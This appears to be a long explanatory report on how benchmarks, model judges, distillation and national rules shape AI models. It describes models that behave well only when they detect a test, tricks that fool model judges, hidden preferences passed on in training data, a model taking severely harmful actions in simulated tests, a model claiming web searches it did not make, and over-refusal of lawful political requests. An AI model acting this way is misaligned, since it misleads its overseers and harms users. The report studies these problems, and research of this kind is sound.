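Safety scores also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic trained one version with tasks that reward a model for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The second version scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic chose the second version and now considers removing those tasks a mistake.

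The tests before release had not included a situation that had no permitted solution and showed mixed signs of being simulated and real. In a new simulated test of such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the situation was fake. They were right, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network.

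### Can good behaviour in a test prove good behaviour elsewhere?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that it cannot. Suppose one model always refuses harmful requests, and another refuses them only when it detects a test. If every question in the test is recognisable, both models get perfect scores. More generally, let *θ* and *θ*′ be two possible dispositions of a model, and let *D* be any set of results the test could produce. If

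$$P_{\theta}(D)=P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for every } D,$$

then no analysis of the results can tell the two dispositions apart, however differently they would lead the model to behave elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow the rules when a prompt clearly signalled a test, to show that such a model is possible. Its behaviour changed when the signal was less explicit. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can reveal failures and provide evidence about the conditions they cover.

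One reply is to make tests so realistic that the model can't tell them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They then counted problems in the new replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. They also measured how far GPT-5.2 could recognise different kinds of test:

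| Source of the conversation or task | GPT-5.2 classified it as a test when asked | GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |

The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. The method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts got seven right.

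Predictions of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst prediction was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

The method also works best for fairly common problems. A harm that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of a few hundred thousand, so developers still need tests that deliberately create dangerous situations. OpenAI has built some of these tests from real incidents with a model that worked on long tasks. It reports that improving the model's results on the tests also made the model behave more safely in real use, which is better evidence of safety than a higher test score alone.

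Researchers can also look for information that behaviour doesn't reveal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during tests so that it behaved as it did with real users. In principle, this method could distinguish the two models in Santos-Grueiro's argument. But it requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. A strong adjustment can also damage the model. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, some adjustments made Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

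## How do benchmarks make models from different developers behave alike?

Developers who train towards the same tests tend to teach their models the same skills and ways of answering. Some tests use one company's model to grade everyone else's, which gives every developer a reason to train for answers that model scores highly. Developers can also raise scores quickly by training on a stronger model's answers, and their own models may then pick up unintended habits from it.

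### The same tests in every announcement

In June 2026 the trade publication R&D World (2026) collected scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for their models. Its table covers six benchmarks, and OpenAI had reported results for GPT-5.5 on five of them:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Complete long programming tasks | 80.3% | 58.6% |
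| SWE-bench Verified | Repair real software | 95.5% | not reported |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 64.5% | 52.2% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer through its screen | 85.0% | 78.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Carry out tasks on a command line | 88.0% | 83.4% |

The gap is unsurprising, since OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February. A table comparing two companies is more likely to include tests that both report, so it may overstate the overlap.

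Developers in other countries use several of the same tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, BrowseComp and SWE-bench Verified. A month earlier, the French company Mistral promoted its programming model Devstral 2 with a SWE-bench Verified score.

Buyers learn little from a score they can't compare with a rival's, so developers have a practical reason to run the same tests. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 with a table comparing it with other leading models. Marie found developers copying whole rows of scores from one another's announcements in September 2026.

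Shared benchmarks probably also lead developers to train their models on some of the same tasks. Companies that sell training environments charge far more for exclusive use, so many developers are likely to settle for tasks that their competitors can also buy.

It is harder to show that aiming for the same benchmarks makes models behave alike. Apple's experiments with pretraining text offer indirect evidence. Models of the same design got very different MMLU scores depending on which benchmark their pretraining text resembled, which suggests that developers who aim for the same benchmark remove one source of difference between their models. But the experiments did not test models from different developers, which also differ in design, data and later training.

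### How a model judge works

Human votes on open-ended answers are slow and expensive to collect, so many benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. The judge receives the user's request, one or two answers, and instructions on what to reward. It returns a score or picks the better answer.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard from 2024, sends each model 805 requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with a fixed set of answers, which GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Every developer who wants to climb this leaderboard therefore needs a model whose answers GPT-4 Turbo rates above its own.

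In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues measured several biases in AI models used to judge other models' answers. When they padded answers with rephrased material, Claude and GPT-3.5 chose the padded version in over 90% of cases, although GPT-4 rarely did. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, but the researchers had too little data to be sure.

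Benchmark designers can reduce the order effect by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. To adjust for length, AlpacaEval 2.0 estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as its competitor's.

A much cruder trick worked despite these corrections. In October 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model" that gave the same answer to every request. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The answer contained no useful content, but it imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so the judge model failed to identify the text it was supposed to grade.

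Judges can be fooled even when they are given the correct answer. In 2025 Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that such judges sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as a correct solution. They largely fixed this by training a judge on examples of empty answers marked as wrong. This makes a judge harder to fool, but developers still have to meet that one judge's standard for a good answer.

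### Judges favour models like themselves

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour other models that resemble them, so leaving a judge's own answers out of the ranking isn't enough to prevent favouritism.

To measure resemblance, they compared how often two models gave the same answer with how often they would agree by chance:

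$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*ₒbₛ is the observed agreement, and *c*ₑₓₚ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 25% of the questions and share a wrong answer on about 8%, so they would agree on about 33%. If they actually agree on 60%, *κ* is 0.4. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

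Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%. Across all nine judges, models that resembled the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The effect was generally weaker for larger judges.

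*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes one likely cause. A judge model that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. It will also reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong, so it underrates models that are more accurate than it is.

A developer who uses such a judge to choose between trial versions of a model will tend to keep those that make the same mistakes as the judge. Using the judge's verdicts as a training reward will strengthen this resemblance. However, both studies measured how judges score finished models, so they do not show how much these practices have made models resemble their judges.

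### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation makes models alike more directly. In a common form, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions, discards the answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models still outperformed other models when all had equal practice, so distillation can produce real gains.

The student model may also pick up its teacher's way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. The student learned all of its teacher's actions but used them with less variety. Its successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%, so closer imitation had little to do with success.

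In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

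The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. According to Reuters, a US official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each view suits the side it came from.

Outsiders can look for traces of distillation in a model's answers. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. The scores didn't simply divide by country. Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3, scored 4.17 and 4.10, but ByteDance's Doubao, also Chinese, scored 3.72. Among American models, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 4.05 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74.

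Lee and colleagues also used adversarial prompts to get models to name their developer. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B identified itself as another company's model in 28.8% of attempts, and the post-trained version did so in 8.2%. These answers look like a sign of distillation, but a model could also learn the wrong name from the many chatbot conversations copied onto the web. Post-training usually teaches a model its proper name, which hides the evidence whatever its source. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results can't settle the dispute about current ones.

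### Habits that come with correct answers

Experiments can show what a student model inherits because researchers control the teacher model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B that differed mainly in how they weighed harm to people against getting a job done. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro.

Both teachers then answered science and reasoning questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers and used the same questions for both teachers. They trained separate copies of three smaller models on each teacher's answers, then gave the copies workplace scenarios in which an agent could reach its goal only by risking harm to someone.

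| Student | Avoided harm after learning from the cautious teacher | Avoided harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

The students' MMLU-Pro scores also rose. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have judged the training successful and missed the change in behaviour. Granite is an IBM model, so the habit also passed between model families.

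At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have continued the same answer with different words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", so a reader would have struggled to find the cause in the text. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the Granite students fell from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Further training on preferred answers made the students more cautious but did not remove the teacher's influence.

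The effect was much weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and it did not consistently change how often students complied with openly harmful requests. The researchers trained the teachers to differ, so ordinary commercial models may pass on smaller differences.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found stereotyping in 10.5% of distilled reasoning models' responses to harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models were only slightly more toxic, and they leaked less private information. This evidence is indirect because the comparison does not isolate what came from the teacher model, so some of these changes may be side effects of the training.

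### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a preference to another through data that seems unrelated to that preference, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a replication, describes the method. Researchers tell a model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They filter out anything except numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. They then ask the copy for its favourite animal.

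The replication confirmed the effect and found that it also occurs with preferences for people. After training on numbers from a teacher model told to love Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers. A copy trained on ordinary numbers named him in about 0.06%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on teacher and student sharing a starting model, and they gave a mathematical reason. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's special training shifts the shared starting parameters by a small amount Δ_T. Its outputs on any given prompt then change by *J*Δ_T, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match those outputs first moves by

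$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T,\quad\text{so}\quad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\geq 0,$$

where *η* is the size of the training step. The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the prompts are only about numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) still found transfer between small models with different starting parameters, training text and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of one Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than any comparison student did, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, 14% did, and their median increase was 2.5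 points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it could depend on using the same standing instructions in training and testing. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions matched, but in 12.9% when they were missing from the test. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and saw no transfer when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B, even with LoRA.

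Broad habits seem to spread between models more easily than rare ones. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), student models picked up benchmark-related behaviour from a teacher model even through lists of numbers. A hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests mostly did not transfer through text sampled from the teacher, although more of it did when students learned from the teacher's probabilities.

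Tang and Yen's results are more relevant to rival companies than the number experiments are, because a company that distils a competitor's model wants useful answers and normally starts from its own model.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two good models agree on many questions because both get them right, so their shared mistakes are better evidence of how alike they are. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on MMLU, where each question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

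Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

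However, random choice is a low standard of comparison, because exam writers include wrong options that look plausible, and many people would choose the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models that both answer correctly will be marked as making the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors as it improves, which could explain part of the trend.

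The answer format can also create patterns. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Forecasting questions have no lettered options, but they have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge. A fair comparison between models and people would need both to answer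 the same questions.

### Rivers of time

Different models can give similar answers even to open-ended questions, which leave more room to differ. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

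Those figures are less dramatic than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers expressing *different* ideas in response to the same request already have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs of answers in the original study were still two to three times as likely as these pairs to exceed 0.8. But that comparison relies on a figure for repeated answers from the same model, so it is weak evidence that models from different developers behave alike.

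Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In the original study's data from 43 open-weight models, 90.2% did. People have used this metaphor since ancient Greece, so the models may just be repeating their training text. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that a language model had written most of them.

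Across 12 topics, prompts that discouraged clichés or obvious answers cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. Part of the similarity between models therefore lies in their default answers, which are also what most benchmarks and users see.

Shared training text probably best explains the agreement about the river, and some stranger agreements. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put questions about 300 writing systems to four families of models and found that they leaned in nearly the same directions. Developers probably did not train for a test on writing systems, but all four families learned from much the same web text. Shared designs may also make models more alike. In Kim and colleagues' larger dataset, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often, though many of them were probably adapted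 from the same pretrained model.

Web text and distillation are also becoming harder to separate, because more of the web consists of model output. Jiang and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's and Qwen's models tended to resemble even models outside their families. Other developers may have trained on these models' answers deliberately, or collected them from the web without knowing it.

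## How do national tests and rules shape models that are used worldwide?

Developers in many countries train for the same tests, so any assumptions in those tests can spread to all their models. Some governments also impose their own tests or conditions before a company may release a model or sell it to public bodies. These requirements can affect people in other countries who use the same models or build on downloaded copies.

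### What MMLU takes for granted

MMLU includes exams in US history, US law and US accounting. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh, Romanou and colleagues measured how much of the test depends on such local knowledge. Annotators reviewed 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. The researchers called a question "culturally sensitive" if at least half of its reviewers thought it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

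By that measure, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but about 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture received 86.5% of the cultural labels and African culture 1.1%.

Developers often use a translated MMLU to test models in other languages, so a model answering in Swahili still has to know American law. When researchers ran the test through Google Translate and paid professionals to check the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, the professionals edited an average of 38.5% of the questions, though some edits only made the wording more natural. A low score in an unchecked language may therefore reflect a poor translation as well as a weak model. Scores also varied about twice as much among languages with little digital text as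 among widely used ones.

The choice of questions affected rankings too. Singh and colleagues compared 14 models' ranks on the whole sample with their ranks on its culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. On average across languages, 3.4 ranks changed on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. Culture may not explain all of that difference. The neutral questions made up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to the overall one. The sensitive questions also came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where some models may be stronger.

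### Tests written for one country

Chinese researchers released two tests in 2023 that contain no translated questions. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school to professional level. CMMLU covers 67 subjects, including Chinese driving rules and food culture, where the right answer in China may be wrong elsewhere. Researchers have since built KMMLU from Korean exams and INCLUDE from local exams in 44 languages.

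These tests can show differences between models that MMLU doesn't. In DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored almost the same on English MMLU, at 85.0% and 84.4%. On C-Eval, Qwen scored 89.2% and Llama scored 72.5%.

Chinese developers regularly publish C-Eval and CMMLU scores, but that does not prove that the tests changed how they trained their models. These developers have Chinese customers and plenty of Chinese text, so they would probably have taught their models about China anyway. In Apple's experiments, a model pretrained on text resembling one test became much better at that test, which shows only that a regional test could influence training.

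### China's required tests, step by step

In China, testing is part of a legal requirement. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public an AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversees this process. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the process in 2024.

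*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the Chinese national standards committee TC260, explains how to test a model. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its text appears in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated in May 2026.

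The company starts from a list of 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image. Others, such as discrimination, violence and breaches of privacy, would be familiar to safety researchers anywhere. The company then writes three banks of questions, updates them at least once a month, and tests its model on random samples:

| What the questions test | Smallest bank allowed | Smallest sample | Result needed |
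|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | at least 90% free of them |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a general-purpose model that declined to discuss China at all would fail. A model must refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. Borderline questions would make it hard to meet both limits, but the company chooses the questions and can leave those out.

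Under TC260's 2024 document, the company may run the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. If it runs the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, its safety assessment and its legal compliance must sign the report. The company submits the report when it registers, and the regulator also makes its own checks. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models and focused heavily on politically sensitive questions.

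The 2025 standard kept the pass marks from the 2024 document but moved the limits on refusals from the main text to an appendix "for reference". The main text still requires 90% of answers to be free of the listed risks. It also tells companies to make models refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so its practical force comes from its use in registration.

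### From the test into the model

The standard encourages companies to train on test questions. It suggests several safety measures, including a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, which the company can use to "optimize the model" before testing it again. The passage has no rule to keep those questions out of the final assessment.

The 90% requirement also gives companies a reason to change the model itself rather than just filter its answers. It applies to "model-generated content", which the Standardization Administration of China defines as the model's direct output before any other processing, so a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user would not help a model meet it.

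Other rules affect pretraining. A company must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, so some developers influenced the test they would have to pass.

The most direct evidence that regulation has changed how companies build models comes from the regulator, the CAC. In a report on a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC credits the developer Baichuan with dropping questionable data sources and adopting strict rules for collecting web pages. It also credits two other companies with improving their systems for blocking political and pornographic content. The CAC had an interest in presenting its campaign as a success. In its introduction to the standard, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete so fiercely.

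### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

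The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability does not explain the larger gap on sensitive ones. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it came out of a university, which could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

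Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and varied only the names of the cities and the government.

| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign country | Refused when set in an invented place |
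|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse when a request involved organising people rather than expressing an opinion. Even when requests supported the government, the models refused 53.7% of those that involved organising, compared with 23.6% of those that involved expressing an opinion. Earlier research found that Chinese social media censors similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

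These refusals seem to go beyond the standard, which tells companies to make their models answer anything that is not obviously extreme. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because a forbidden answer could have worse consequences for them than a needless refusal. The 5% limit should discourage this, but it covers only the permitted questions that a company puts in its own question bank. Confusion alone does not explain the refusals. When asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four models correctly recognised 95.2% of the critical opinions as involving no mobilisation.

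American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although China's rules do not govern them. The gap was much larger for Chinese models, which is consistent with regulation having an effect, but data and company policy may also contribute.

### Does the language matter?

Studies differ on how far the restrictions extend to languages other than Chinese. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the Moonshot AI model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which the answers were almost identical in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

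The two tests measured slightly different things. A refusal restricts information but may not repeat a talking point, and a consumer chatbot may have filters that a downloaded model lacks. Liu and colleagues also found that models can restrict answers differently depending on the language. The Chinese models they tested usually refused outright in English. In Chinese, 23% of political answers avoided the request in another way, such as by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these answers.

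Chinese training text probably has an effect of its own. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers closer to Beijing's views when researchers questioned them in Chinese rather than English.

Users outside China can encounter these restrictions even on subjects that have little to do with Chinese politics. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek withheld key information and inserted Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonian security. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

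In ordinary business use, outright refusals seem rare. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight models from Chinese providers, or 0.08%. Most of the refusals involved company reports that named Chinese political leaders. No other model in the study refused anything.

### Do the restrictions travel with the weights?

A company can restrict a model's answers with a filter around the model or by training the restrictions into its parameters, called weights. The filter works only on the company's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights also gets the restrictions in them. According to CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, the study R1dacted ran DeepSeek-R1 locally, outside DeepSeek's service, and still found censorship.

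Users can remove much of an open-weight model's political refusal behaviour. *Refusal Steering* (2025) cut political refusals in a Qwen model from 92.35% to 23.82% while largely preserving its general abilities and its refusals of harmful requests. A model that no longer refuses may still give incomplete or biased answers. The method left the model's knowledge unchanged, so the model could not supply facts missing from its training.

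Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may not pass on the original model's censorship. The American company CTGT trained a financial reasoning model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the new model did not inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, whereas the new model's answer was that there was. The experiment covered only one pair of models and did not show why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says that those do not use Chinese ones.

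The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found, less reassuringly, that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove "information guidance", its term for shaping opinion through the content of answers rather than simply blocking them. The findings may be compatible. A refusal is easy to recognise and train away, while a developer may not notice a slanted answer, particularly on an unfamiliar subject. A developer who adapts Chinese weights also starts with everything the original model learned, whereas a distilled student learns only from the answers its developer collects.

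### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, conducted the Kimi evaluation. It had earlier compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

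These tests measure political behaviour that ability scores do not. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, but a buyer could not tell from those scores how Kimi answers political questions in Chinese. However, CAISI's political score covers only one government's narratives, so it cannot show whether a model favours another government's. The setting was not neutral either. In NIST's announcement of the first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that the report showed American dominance.

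CAISI's ability tests raise a different problem, because the size of China's lag depends on which tests are used. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, puts V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

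CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it did not pick them based on how badly DeepSeek scored. DeepSeek also could not have trained on PortBench's questions. However, outsiders cannot check PortBench for errors, and it may measure a skill that DeepSeek had given less attention. Either problem could explain a lower score on PortBench even if the public scores were not inflated.

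CAISI's evaluations serve as advice for buyers and officials. Unlike China's tests, they are not a condition for releasing a model, and there is no good evidence yet that they have changed how Chinese developers train their models.

### American purchasing rules and the EU's AI Act

The US government has also set political conditions for the models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and ask sellers for documentation. The office did not set a national question bank or a pass mark like China's.

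OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. Both had worked on the problem before the order, so the timing is weak evidence that the order influenced them. The order covers only federal purchases, but a developer that trains one model for all its customers could pass any changes on to the public. This effect is expected but has not yet been documented.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several places where the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies on benchmarks. Benchmarks are to inform the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" systems. They can also help officials decide whether a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more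 than 10²⁵ operations, so a developer cannot easily escape those duties by making the model score badly.

Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's own research centre, warn policymakers not to trust benchmarks too much. They reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and grouped the problems under nine headings, including poor documentation, cultural bias and commercial incentives to cheat. Because they deliberately looked for criticism, the review shows the range of possible faults but not how common each one is. They recommend that officials examine benchmarks as closely as the models themselves. Most claims about how the Act's use of benchmarks will change training are still predictions.

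### The "Benchmark Trap"

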